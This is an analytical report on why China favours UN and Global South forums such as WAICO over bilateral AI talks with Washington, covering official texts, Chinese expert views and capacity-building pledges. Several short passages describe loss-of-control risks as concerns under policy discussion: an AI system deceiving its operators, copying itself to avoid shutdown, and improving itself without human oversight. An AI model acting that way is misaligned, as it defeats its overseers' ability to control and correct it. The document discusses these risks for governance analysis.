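# China's preference for UN and Global South forums over bilateral AI talks with Washington

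## The two routes and how they came about

Since October 2023 the Chinese government has argued that states, including developing countries, should make the rules for artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through the United Nations, which it wants to be the "main channel." In July 2026 it also founded an intergovernmental body in Shanghai, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It held bilateral talks on AI with the United States in 2024 and 2026, and Chinese experts disagree about how much weight those talks deserve.

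The UN route means dealing with AI through UN bodies and other forums open to all states, including those China has founded for developing countries. Direct talks are official discussions of AI between the Chinese and US governments alone. China counts itself part of the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific. President Xi Jinping presented the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as an answer to the Global South's call, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

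China's preference for the UN route is a matter of emphasis, seen in what its doctrine puts first, where its diplomats spend their effort, and which institutions its government has chosen to build. China is still willing to talk to Washington. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold an official AI dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed this in public statements. The titles of two reports from the next few days show China's support for dialogue: The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) and Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

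### Forums and tracks

Each of the 193 members of the UN General Assembly has one vote, so Laos's vote counts as much as that of the United States. But the Assembly's resolutions on subjects like AI are recommendations, and a draft that nearly every member can accept usually leaves the contested points vague.

WAICO is part of the UN route but is not a UN body. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent organization that is to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. Its 29 founding members, which include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, make up less than a sixth of the UN's membership.

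One route is through a small group of states that chooses its own members, such as the G7, a club of seven rich democracies. Governments with similar laws and interests can agree faster and in more detail, but countries outside the group have no say in the result. Chinese officials object to this kind of rule-making, which they call "small circles". *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) found that China had been vocal about equal participation since around 2019, and quoted official language against "exclusive blocs" that hold back other countries' technology. By 2024 China could point to the network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models, which the United States, Britain and several other countries had agreed to form. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) noted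 that China was not part of the network.

Some meetings fit none of these types neatly. Britain chose the guests for its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but they were hardly a like-minded group. The United States and China both signed the summit's declaration, along with 27 others.

Talks between two governments need only two consents. They do need both, and they stop when either side stays away.

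Diplomats also classify talks by who is speaking. In Track 1, officials speak for their governments and can commit them. In Track 2, experts from two countries talk unofficially, and they can say much more because they commit nobody. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that has brought together senior Chinese and Western scientists, are a wider version of Track 2. In 2023 the participants made a recommendation, for which no government was responsible, that AI systems have "red lines" and that operators immediately shut down any system that crossed one, including every copy.

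There is also a mixed form, called Track 1.5. In August 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, a US non-profit, brought together about 40 officials, scholars and business people in Beijing, according to Feng's *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026). The theme was stable relations in general rather than AI.

### Why the choice matters for AI

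Companies and laboratories in the United States and China build most of the leading AI systems, while nearly every country will be affected by them. Wasil and Durgin cited 2022 figures showing that 28 percent of the world's top AI researchers came from the United States and 26 percent from China. No third country has caught up with either since then. At the Shanghai conference where China announced WAICO, UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued that no handful of countries or companies should govern a technology that will shape everyone's future.

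If Washington and Beijing agreed on a safety test that developers must run before releasing a powerful model, each could enforce it at home, and together they would reach most of the developers who matter. But they could not claim that Brazil or Kenya had consented to the test, or that it covered the harms those countries worry about. A UN body could make that claim with more justification, but it would need the host government's permission to enter a laboratory in California or Hangzhou.

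How much this matters depends on the danger in question. Frontier AI risk is the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems, through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. After President Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter from aisafetychina, summarized several articles by Chinese experts. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University worried that AI would give non-state actors the means to carry out cyber and biological attacks. Misuse of this kind would include a terrorist group using a model to help design a pathogen. Xiao also described a malfunction in which one side's AI system goes wrong and the other side mistakes the error for a deliberate attack.

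Loss of control could involve, for example, a system that deceives its operators and copies itself to other computers so that the operators cannot switch it off. TC260, China's main committee for cybersecurity standards, raised a similar concern in a 2024 text quoted by Wasil and Durgin, telling providers to treat with caution any model able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself.

These dangers call for different forums. A direct line between Washington and Beijing would help keep one military from misreading the other's malfunction, and including the other 191 UN member states would add little. Misuse is harder to assign to a forum, because a criminal can run a freely downloadable model almost anywhere. Other needs fall outside frontier AI risk altogether. Many developing countries need equipment, training, models and advice before they can use or regulate AI. This help is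 called capacity building, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing on nuclear command would not provide it.

### From October 2023 to December 2026

Qiao-Franco and van Beek trace the background to both routes to 2015, when the United States stopped Intel and other chipmakers from supplying Chinese supercomputing laboratories. Later US export controls also restricted sales of advanced chips and related technology. Chinese scholars came to believe that the West was not a willing partner, and many advised the government to look for partners in the Global South instead. This is one account, and Western officials would give a different one, but it suggests that the UN route appealed partly because other options were no longer available.

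The main events since then, by year:

| Year | UN route | Direct talks |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, from October | October: China issues its Global AI Governance Initiative | November: Presidents Biden and Xi agree to start government talks on AI |
| 2024 | March: the General Assembly adopts its first resolution on AI, a US draft; July: it adopts a Chinese draft on capacity building | May: officials hold the first round of talks; November: Biden and Xi agree that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons |
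| 2025 | July: China proposes WAICO; August: the General Assembly creates a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance | No formal talks on AI risk |
| 2026 | July: 29 countries sign WAICO's founding agreement | May: Trump and Xi agree to open an official AI dialogue; September: officials discuss AI within the trade consultations; September: the two governments agree on the incident channel; November: Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen; December: the two are due to meet in Miami |

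The newsletter aisafetychina called the 2025 gap in US-China AI talks a freeze, and counted two years between the talks of May 2024 and the agreement of May 2026. During that gap, China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on July 26, 2025, at the opening of Shanghai's World AI Conference, as Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) reported. But the WAICO signing a year later fell between two summits with Trump, so the timing alone does not show that one route displaced the other.

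The numbering of the talks in the September 2026 agreement can confuse a newcomer. A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson announced the "first dialogue" on AI that month, in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, but officials had already met on AI in 2024. This would also explain why China's announcement of the new dialogue two days later, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), set the "next round" for November.

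The American and Chinese accounts also use different names for the new forum. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and said both sides had agreed on the term, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, kept writing "artificial intelligence" when referring to the same dialogue.

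### Chinese expert writing as evidence

Outsiders see the Chinese debate about the two routes mostly through signed articles by experts at universities and think tanks. They advise the government but do not speak for it, a warning aisafetychina also attached to the articles it summarized. Some are closer to the government than others. For example, Fu Ying, who in Munich in February 2026 urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

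Open criticism of declared policy is rare in this literature. A Tsinghua professor is unlikely to write that the UN is the wrong place for AI, so the absence of such statements is weak evidence that every professor agrees with the policy. Disagreement tends to show in which danger an author discusses first, how much detail each proposal gets, and what the author dismisses as unrealistic.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, for example, wrote an article during Trump's visit that listed in detail what China and the United States could exchange, from reports of safety incidents to methods of testing models. She added that global AI governance must not become a closed club and must include the Global South. She may believe the second point, or she may have included it out of deference to official doctrine; the article doesn't show which. It is safest to treat both points as her published position.

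Such an article does show that a Chinese expert could publish the argument at that moment, and that people who advise officials are airing it. This has some value because no single office makes Chinese AI policy. Qiao-Franco and van Beek described policymaking in the field as highly contested and involving many actors, despite the central government's influence.

Chinese expert commentary is much less useful for predicting policy. In its work plans for both 2023 and 2024, China's State Council proposed to submit a draft AI law to the legislature, and in March 2024 scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law. A year later, more urgent economic problems had taken priority over the legislation. Sometimes the experts look prescient. Zhao Hai, of the same academy, called at Davos in January 2026 for the two governments to revive their AI talks, and in May the two presidents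 agreed to do so. The dates are consistent with Zhao having helped to bring that about, having known it was coming, or simply having made a sensible suggestion at a good time.

The articles also can't be used to estimate how many people share a view. Wasil and Durgin searched in Chinese for terms such as "existential risk", favored senior figures, and kept only statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security. They disclosed these choices and their lack of access to private discussions. Their collection can show that some eminent Chinese scientists fear losing control of AI, but not how common that fear is in their profession. The articles in aisafetychina are biased by their timing. They appeared around a summit, when *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, was also presenting AI safety as a challenge the two countries shared. Recommending talks with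 Washington was probably easier that week than it would have been just after new export controls.

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", as Qiao-Franco and van Beek explained, so a Chinese text about AI *anquan* may concern a faulty model, a threat to the state, or both.

Official accounts need the same care, because each government chooses what to report. After the Shenzhen meeting of November 19, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account of the same meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi asked both countries to coordinate against AI's security risks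 and keep the technology under human control, but does not mention military decisions.

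## The Chinese case for the United Nations as the main channel

China makes most of its case for the UN route in four official texts. The Foreign Ministry published two of them, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. The third is a white paper on global governance that the State Council Information Office, which handles the government's publicity, issued in June 2026. The fourth is Xi Jinping's speech a month later at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. All four are closer to lists of principles than to arguments. Chinese diplomats and scholars have explained the reasons behind those principles more clearly.

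### What "main channel" means

The official wording varies. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not use the phrase "main channel" and only supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" about a new institution to govern AI. Chinese officials were using the phrase by May 2024, in their first AI talks with the United States, according to a post from that year in Geopolitechs, a newsletter by a former international lawyer. The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) uses it in a point about digital governance as a whole. The white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), from China's State Council Information Office, gives the UN a "central role" in AI and keeps "main channel" for cyberspace and digital matters. In Shanghai, Xi spoke only of the UN's "important role," in a speech published by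 China Daily as *Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026).

Xi's wording probably does not signal a retreat. Zhou Haibing, deputy head of China's economic planning agency, had used the stronger phrase at the white paper's launch in June, as Zhao (2026) reported in *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun used it again on September 28, when a reporter asked whether the new AI dialogue with Washington marked a shift in China's position. He said that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the American side, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

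The Chinese case for the UN as the main channel leaves room for other forums. Zeng Yi, a Chinese Academy of Sciences professor who also served on the UN's advisory body for AI, said in October 2025 that nobody could expect one platform to solve every problem. According to his account in CGTN's *Expert* (2025), groups such as the G20 handle their own challenges, and only the UN can bring the efforts together. Digital Watch's *Chinese leading AI expert argues for AI governance by the UN* summarizes a Chinese expert's article that describes a similar arrangement, a network of organizations with the UN as its hub.

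To support China's position, an argument must show that the UN should come before other forums where states deal with AI, not just that it should be one of them. The weaker claim is fairly uncontroversial, since the United States itself drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI.

### Rules that bind all need the consent of all

The white paper starts from sovereign equality, the UN Charter principle that all states have the same legal standing. China's State Council Information Office wrote that global governance "cannot be dominated by a select few developed nations" and that rules gain broad recognition and a solid legal basis only when all countries take part as equals.

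China's argument is roughly that AI rules for all states should come from the UN, because it is the one standing body in which nearly every state can give or refuse its consent. International law, with few exceptions, binds a state only to rules it has accepted. Because AI's harms cross borders, rules that bind only some states leave everyone exposed to what happens in the rest. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a late-2025 report from the World Internet Conference, a forum that China has hosted since 2014, supports the point about borders. The report, written by a team led by Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, states that single countries struggle to constrain AI through regulation, while none can escape its effects.

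Xue Lan, dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, made a more practical case in an interview with *People's Daily* at the end of July 2026, translated by the newsletter Pekingnology (2026). Xue said that the UN, with 193 members, has convening power and legitimacy, and that a country that refuses to carry out a UN measure will face moral condemnation. Condemnation needs no legal force, which suits a General Assembly that can only make recommendations, but it has little effect on a government that doesn't mind being condemned. Xue also called it "a complete misconception" that WAICO might replace the UN, and said the new organization would complement the UN by helping turn its measures into action.

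Many useful rules, however, do not have to bind every country. When only a few governments host the developers a rule would cover, as with a safety test for the most powerful models, waiting for the other members to agree would let any of them delay it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs recommended consensus and "a gradual approach" in 2023, but that approach may be too slow if a new technology can arrive "like a tsunami," as Xue puts it.

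Geopolitechs also prefers the UN, but notes that states have negotiated treaties outside it before, at diplomatic conferences. They agreed the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines this way. The example supports both sides of the argument, because it shows that a smaller group of states can act without the UN, but also that the powers that matter most may then stay out, as China and the United States have done.

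The consent argument supports the UN as the main channel for rules that must apply everywhere, because no other body has enough members to provide universal consent. WAICO, for example, has only 29 founders. For rules aimed at a handful of leading developers, the argument supports a UN role but not much more.

### The equal right to develop AI

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs declared in the Initiative that every country should have the same right to develop and use AI, however big or powerful it is and whatever its "social system." The words "social system" matter because China could not expect a seat among the G7's democracies, however good its models became. The ministry also opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, a description that plainly covers US export controls.

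Chinese diplomats have since said what equality would involve. At a UN meeting in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu asked for equal participation, decision-making and benefits, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025). In Geneva in July 2026, ambassador Jia Guide defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without anyone forcing it to take sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026).

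The Chinese argument for defending this right through the UN is that a few advanced states writing the rules alone will write them to suit themselves, and can make access to chips or models depend on accepting those rules. States outside the group can defend their right to develop AI only if they have a vote, so the rules should be made in a body that gives them one. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) summarizes an analysis by a Chinese research institute that names two such groups: the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 has worked on common rules, and the US-EU Trade and Technology Council. The expert in Digital Watch's summary made a milder complaint about the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, saying it was not open enough to serve as a global platform.

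A UN majority cannot secure chips for China, however, because export controls are American law and no UN vote can oblige an American company to sell to China or anyone else. In *Forum*, a collection of comments on Xi's speech from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, Johanna Costigan observed that China's economic weight makes its claim to belong to the developing world harder to sustain. She also doubted that Beijing would extend its respect for diversity to Taiwan, which is building a language model on local data to reduce its dependence on Chinese models.

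Even if the whole argument is correct, it only justifies rejecting closed clubs. Any forum open to all states would satisfy it, including the UN and WAICO. Putting the UN first requires another reason, such as the size of its membership.

### Access as the nearer danger

Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who worried about AI misuse and military misunderstanding after the May summit, also wrote the clearest statement of the development argument, in a July 2026 article subtitled "From principles to practice." Xiao wrote it as a commentator for the state broadcaster CGTN. Xiao is vice dean of the institute that Xue heads, so their views are not fully independent.

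Xiao (2026) argued in *China's vision for global AI governance* that for many countries in the Global South, uses of AI in fields such as health care, education and farming are often "more immediate than debates over frontier model governance." Xiao also cited a warning from the UN's scientific panel on AI that the divide between countries increasingly depends on who has the capacity to shape AI's future, and less on access alone. Xiao counted export controls on chips among the barriers creating new divides, but acknowledged that every country has legitimate security concerns.

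Xue's interviewer, Yang Qiaochu, said an Ethiopian representative at the Shanghai conference had found Chinese AI particularly useful because it could support Amharic. Yang put the number of Amharic users at more than 100 million. Xue answered that perhaps only China and the United States could afford to develop the largest models, but that other countries had plenty of room to innovate in applying them. Xi pledged training for developing countries and put the same concern in moral terms, warning against "new historical injustice in AI."

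The Chinese case for the UN assumes that international bodies should focus on the needs that most of their members feel. Most countries are already losing out because they lack models, computing power and trained people, whereas frontier AI risk comes from systems that few countries build, and its worst forms have not happened. Most of the countries concerned belong to the UN and none of them takes part in talks between Washington and Beijing, so on this reasoning the main discussion should take place at the UN.

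But a more distant danger can still be worse. A country with hardly any AI of its own can suffer from a pathogen that a criminal designed with someone else's model, and it will probably have fewer hospitals to cope with the outbreak. In Pekingnology's translation, Xue divided AI's risks into misuse, loss of control and systemic effects on society, called loss of control "the most concerning one," and said that the first two had already begun to emerge. On Xue's own account, then, frontier AI risk is not a distant matter that can wait until access improves.

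The part of the argument that holds up is a good reason to make the UN the main channel for capacity building, but it has little bearing on where states should deal with frontier AI risk. Xiao does not appear to disagree. In another article, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao described AI safety as one of the few areas where the two countries could still engage constructively.

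### Who defines the danger

In Shanghai, Xi called on countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI, but he named no country. The white paper was slightly more direct. It accused "some countries" of overstretching national security to hold back others' technology and of building "small yards with high walls," a play on the Biden administration's description of its export controls as a high fence around a small yard.

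Others have made the same complaint about direct talks. Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state television, often signals official thinking. On August 30, 2026, a few weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, it accused the United States of trying to make its own "safety boundaries" the default rules for the whole world, as Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted in an Asia Times (2026) survey of Chinese commentary, expected Washington to use the talks to seek rules that would permanently disadvantage other nations, and to concede nothing on export controls.

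Neither Chen nor the post spelled out the full argument, but it can be inferred. The government that sets an agenda largely decides which dangers count. Washington wants to discuss frontier AI risk and also treats China's progress in AI as a threat. If Beijing signs a bilateral text agreeing that the most capable models are dangerous, American officials can cite it as a reason to keep advanced chips from China. Beijing is therefore safer defining the risks in a forum whose agenda Washington does not control.

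The history of the controls is evidence against this. The United States banned exports of high-end Nvidia chips to China from October 2022, before the two governments had held any official talks on AI, so it did not need a joint definition of risk to impose the ban. Washington has not set the agenda alone either. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, wrote that in 2024 the US side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. Geopolitechs gave a compatible account from the Chinese side, reporting that the delegation was led by the Foreign Ministry's department for North America rather than the department that negotiates on AI governance.

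Beijing had yet to publicly set out a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue, according to a September 2026 article from Tsinghua University's CISS, a center for security studies. That leaves Washington's agenda as the only one for the talks. China could change this by publishing its own agenda, which would not require going to the UN.

This argument is really about the terms of direct talks. The Yuyuantantian post called for "all participating parties" to draw the line between real threats and mere competition together, which two delegations could do in bilateral talks. It also called for proof that American companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, as a condition for substantive discussion and not as a reason to refuse it. At most, the argument supports the UN as a second forum for testing definitions that one government might skew to its advantage.

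### Outlasting changes in Washington

The white paper also criticizes the United States, which it calls "a certain major power," as unreliable. It says the country has withdrawn from international organizations and agreements, cut off funding to key bodies and paralyzed the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes. Xue told *People's Daily* that there was "little reason to expect more" from the Americans in this area at present.

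Such doubts are older than Trump's second term. In 2024 Geopolitechs found that the Chinese government and Chinese companies had little confidence in American AI regulation, which rested on companies' voluntary promises and an executive order that might not survive the coming election. Chen Xia made a similar point about 2026, calling Trump's overture to China a maneuver for the midterms, after which Washington's containment policy would become more obvious.

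No official text combines these remarks into one argument, but they fit together easily. An arrangement between two governments lasts only while both want it. American policy on AI can change with each presidential election, and the two countries held no formal talks on AI risk in 2025. The UN has 193 members and keeps meeting even when one loses interest. On this reasoning, states that want lasting rules should make them through the UN.

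A UN body can outlast a US administration without influencing it. If the United States, which hosts many of the leading AI laboratories, ignores the UN's rules, they will have little practical effect even if they remain in place. China's State Council Information Office came close to conceding this when it described multilateral agendas as "often left discussed but undecided, or decided but not implemented," and blamed countries that neglect their obligations.

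The UN also needs money to survive. According to the white paper, China's share of the UN's regular budget rose from under 1 percent in 2000 to over 20 percent in 2025, second only to the United States' share. It is less clear whether China would make up for lost American contributions. *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, reads the white paper as a balancing act between global ambitions and financial restraint.

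Durability is a good reason to prefer the UN as the main channel for slow work, such as scientific assessments or shared technical standards. It matters much less in an emergency, when the sitting US president has to respond.

### Safety in the official texts

All these arguments concern who should make the rules. On the dangers that the rules should prevent, the official texts are brief:

| Text | Human control | Misuse | Warning and response |
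|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, 2023 | AI always under human control | Joint work against misuse by terrorists, extremists and organized crime | Testing by level of risk; rapid response |
| Action Plan, 2025 | Controllability as a general aim | Ways of tracing AI services | Shared information on risks and threats; emergency response |
| White paper, 2026 | Weapons under human control at all times | Listed among new security risks | Better emergency response by the UN in general |
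| Xi's speech, 2026 | AI always under human control; measures to "forestall loss of control" | Prevention of abuse and malicious use | Technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response |

None of these entries sets a deadline, defines a threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous, or creates a body to check compliance. The Action Plan, the most detailed, includes a system for testing AI's risks and more research to make models interpretable, so that people can work out why a model behaves as it does. It also proposes, under capacity building, platforms through which countries would recognize each other's safety assessments, but it does not specify which models they would assess or what would count as a pass.

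Several specialists still saw something new in Xi's speech. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's forum that it contained Xi's first known reference specifically to loss of control over AI. Arcesati added that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and said it was unclear whether China's leaders share the worries of foreign safety researchers. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thought it significant that Xi gave AI's risks and early warning such prominence, since leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks. Lu also noted that China so far imposes only modest requirements on the general-purpose models themselves.

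Chinese officials can be more specific when they write for a domestic audience. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) reports that on September 14, 2026, they released the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, with an updated classification of risks and recommendations on technical countermeasures. China could draft the Initiative and Xi's speech without anyone else's approval, so the need for agreement among many governments doesn't explain why these international texts are vaguer. Their drafters may have wanted wording that any government could later endorse, or they may have wanted to avoid specific commitments. Ambassador Fu Cong was similarly general at the Security Council on November 24, 2026, when he warned that AI could drive conflicts to escalate and asked all states to strengthen unity and cooperation,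 as Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reported.

Scholars have offered more precise ideas than the four official texts. Xue named a stage that humanity must avoid, in which AI systems keep improving themselves without human engineers and nobody can tell how capable they will become. None of the official texts mentions self-improvement. The World Internet Conference report draws possible models from existing institutions, including the World Health Organization's rules for reporting epidemics and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. An equivalent for AI would need access to Chinese laboratories as well as American ones, which the Chinese government has not offered in any of the four texts.

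## Capacity-building plans and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Most of China's AI governance commitments that outsiders could verify concern capacity building. Since 2024 the Chinese government has promised developing countries courses, training places and regional centers, and it wants WAICO to focus on similar work.

### A resolution, a plan and a group of friends

The UN General Assembly adopted China's draft resolution on capacity building on July 1, 2024, without a vote. More than 140 states had co-sponsored it, and the United States supported it. The resolution, which covers only non-military AI, encourages states to help developing countries obtain and use AI through training, shared knowledge and technical assistance. It also calls for an open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. Chinese diplomats could read that as a complaint about export controls, but American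 diplomats could accept it because it doesn't mention chips or name any country. The resolution did not create a fund, set a target or appoint anyone to monitor whether developing countries received the help.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented a more definite proposal, China's AI Capacity-Building Action Plan, at a meeting in New York on September 25, 2024. The plan has five aims: better digital infrastructure, wider use of AI in industry, a more skilled population, secure and diverse data, and safe and controllable AI. It also lists ten things China would do. Most of them, such as exchanging experience, are so open-ended that China could hardly fail to do them. The exception is a promise to hold ten training courses or seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025.

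There is some evidence that China has delivered the training. The Foreign Ministry held workshops in Shanghai that September and in Beijing in May 2025, with participants from dozens of countries. Other Chinese ministries also train foreign officials, so the total may well have reached ten. But a count of courses shows only that people attended. A more useful measure would be whether participants can apply the training, such as whether a Zambian regulator can now test a model before a ministry buys it, but China does not seem to have published such results.

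In December 2024 China and Zambia launched the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which they chair together. Representatives of more than 80 countries came to the first meeting. A UN "group of friends" is an informal set of delegations that meet to promote a subject, with no powers and usually no budget. This one keeps capacity building on the UN's agenda and gives China an African partner in presenting it, but it does not provide training itself. According to Caixin Global, a Chinese business news service, the plan for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) accelerated after China and Zambia had promoted capacity building at UN headquarters.

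China also leads a Group of Friends of Global Governance, which has a wider remit. In July 2026 the American news site Semafor reported on a meeting of the group in Geneva, one floor below the main stage of a UN conference on AI. Chinese officials and executives explained to ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and other countries how freely available Chinese models could help their economies.

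### The promises of July 2026

Xi Jinping made larger promises at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. According to Caixin Global, he said China would provide 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. It would also set up centers for cooperation on AI applications with six blocs: BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the African Union, the Arab League, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States. And it would install Mazu, a Chinese AI system that warns of dangerous weather, in 30 countries.

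Five thousand places over five years is 1,000 a year. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, has 134 members, so an even split would give each of them seven or eight places annually. Seven trained people would make a noticeable difference to a regulator with 20 employees. A country that wanted its own AI industry would need far more, as well as computers for them to work on.

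In Shanghai, Cambodian Prime Minister Hun Manet asked for developing countries to have wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global, and Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional WAICO office for Central Asia. China's pledges focused mostly on training people and on AI applications. China can provide training places at little cost, but advanced chips are scarce there, partly because of export controls, and it seems unlikely to ship many of them abroad as aid.

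It is too early to judge whether China will deliver on its July promises. Bilal Habib Qazi, an analyst at the Institute of Regional Studies in Islamabad, wrote in Asia Times (2026) that China's offer addressed a real gap and that officials in Southeast Asia and the Arab world had reason to take it seriously. But he thought the harder test was whether the places and centers would appear at the promised scale. He also recalled that after the 2025 conference, independent observers had found few public details about China's plans and no clear way to carry them out. Semafor quoted Kyle Chan, who writes a newsletter on Chinese technology, as saying that China's AI diplomacy efforts "don't have much substance."

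UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined a capacity-building network started by the UN, and that the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development. A forum held alongside the conference included a roundtable for what appears to be the same network, according to *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time* (2026), from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. China is therefore taking part in the UN's effort while building a second one in Shanghai, and a developing country may soon have to send its few AI specialists to both.

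### Open models as aid

A Chinese company can also help other countries by releasing an open-weight model, which means publishing the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own computers and alter it. Users pay no subscription, and sensitive data can stay in their country.

The developer also can't take the model back. That became a selling point in June 2026, when the US government abruptly placed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two models from the American company Anthropic. Semafor reported that this severely disrupted foreign companies and governments that had been using them. In Geneva the following month, Wang Jian, who was the chief architect of Alibaba's cloud business and now heads a government-backed research institute, compared Chinese AI to energy, a resource that other countries could draw on. He told Semafor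 that "having a choice for the rest of the world is very important."

A US State Department spokesperson told Semafor that Chinese offers of partnership give way to dependence on Chinese infrastructure and on poor Chinese technical standards. This argument is less convincing for a downloaded model than for a port or a telephone network, because a ministry can keep running the model whatever Beijing later decides. But if the ministry's servers, cloud contract and engineers are all Chinese, it still depends on China even though the model's parameters are free.

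Some African officials are hedging. Nkundwe Mwasaga, who runs Tanzania's commission for information technology, said that America "leads the pack" and China was catching up. The commission is developing a national model that start-ups could build on using either Chinese or American AI. The director of Cameroon's information technology agency described a trial of a small model for civil servants, trained on government data and running on an IBM mainframe. Tanzania and Cameroon have both signed WAICO's founding agreement, so signing evidently did not commit them to Chinese technology.

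Semafor's reporter heard other worries in Geneva. Developers of Chinese open-weight models have not disclosed their training data, and the models can repeat Beijing's framing of sensitive subjects such as Taiwan. Samm Sacks, an American analyst of Chinese technology policy, answered that the censorship is not uniform and that users can change the restrictions because they have the models' parameters. But the same access often lets users remove safety restrictions too.

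### Is capacity building safety work?

Chinese officials present capacity building as a contribution to safety as well as development. The 2024 plan included safe AI among its five aims, and the 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan listed mutual recognition of safety assessments under capacity building. This goes beyond the argument that every country has an equal right to develop AI, since that argument does not depend on safety.

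The case for capacity-building is roughly that training makes AI safer where people use it. AI systems reach every country, including those with no say in how they are built. A government without trained people can't examine a diagnostic model before its hospitals adopt it, notice when the model starts to fail, or work out who used a voice-cloning program to rob pensioners. It also can't contribute much when other states write a testing standard, and it is less likely to apply a standard that it did not help write and does not understand.

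Capacity building can reduce many everyday harms. In his Shanghai speech, Thai Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul called for AI to be used against online fraud, scams and human trafficking. Criminal gangs run many of Southeast Asia's scam centers from Cambodia and Myanmar, both founding members of WAICO. Better-trained investigators there could protect people well beyond the region, if their governments let them work. Trained engineers can also patch vulnerable software faster, which matters more now that AI can find the flaws. They can also catch malfunctions in ordinary uses, such as a model that gives bad dosing advice in a language its developer never tested.

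The case is weaker for frontier AI risk. If a system learned to deceive its operators during development, it would probably do so first in an American or Chinese laboratory, and training officials in Lusaka would not prevent it. The same is true of the runaway self-improvement that worries Xue Lan, the Tsinghua University dean. Nor would training make it easier to clear up a military misunderstanding between Washington and Beijing. If a criminal used AI to design a pathogen, training could help a health ministry detect the outbreak sooner, but it would not stop the criminal from using the model. Mazu may save many lives by protecting people from storms, but it does not address dangers from AI.

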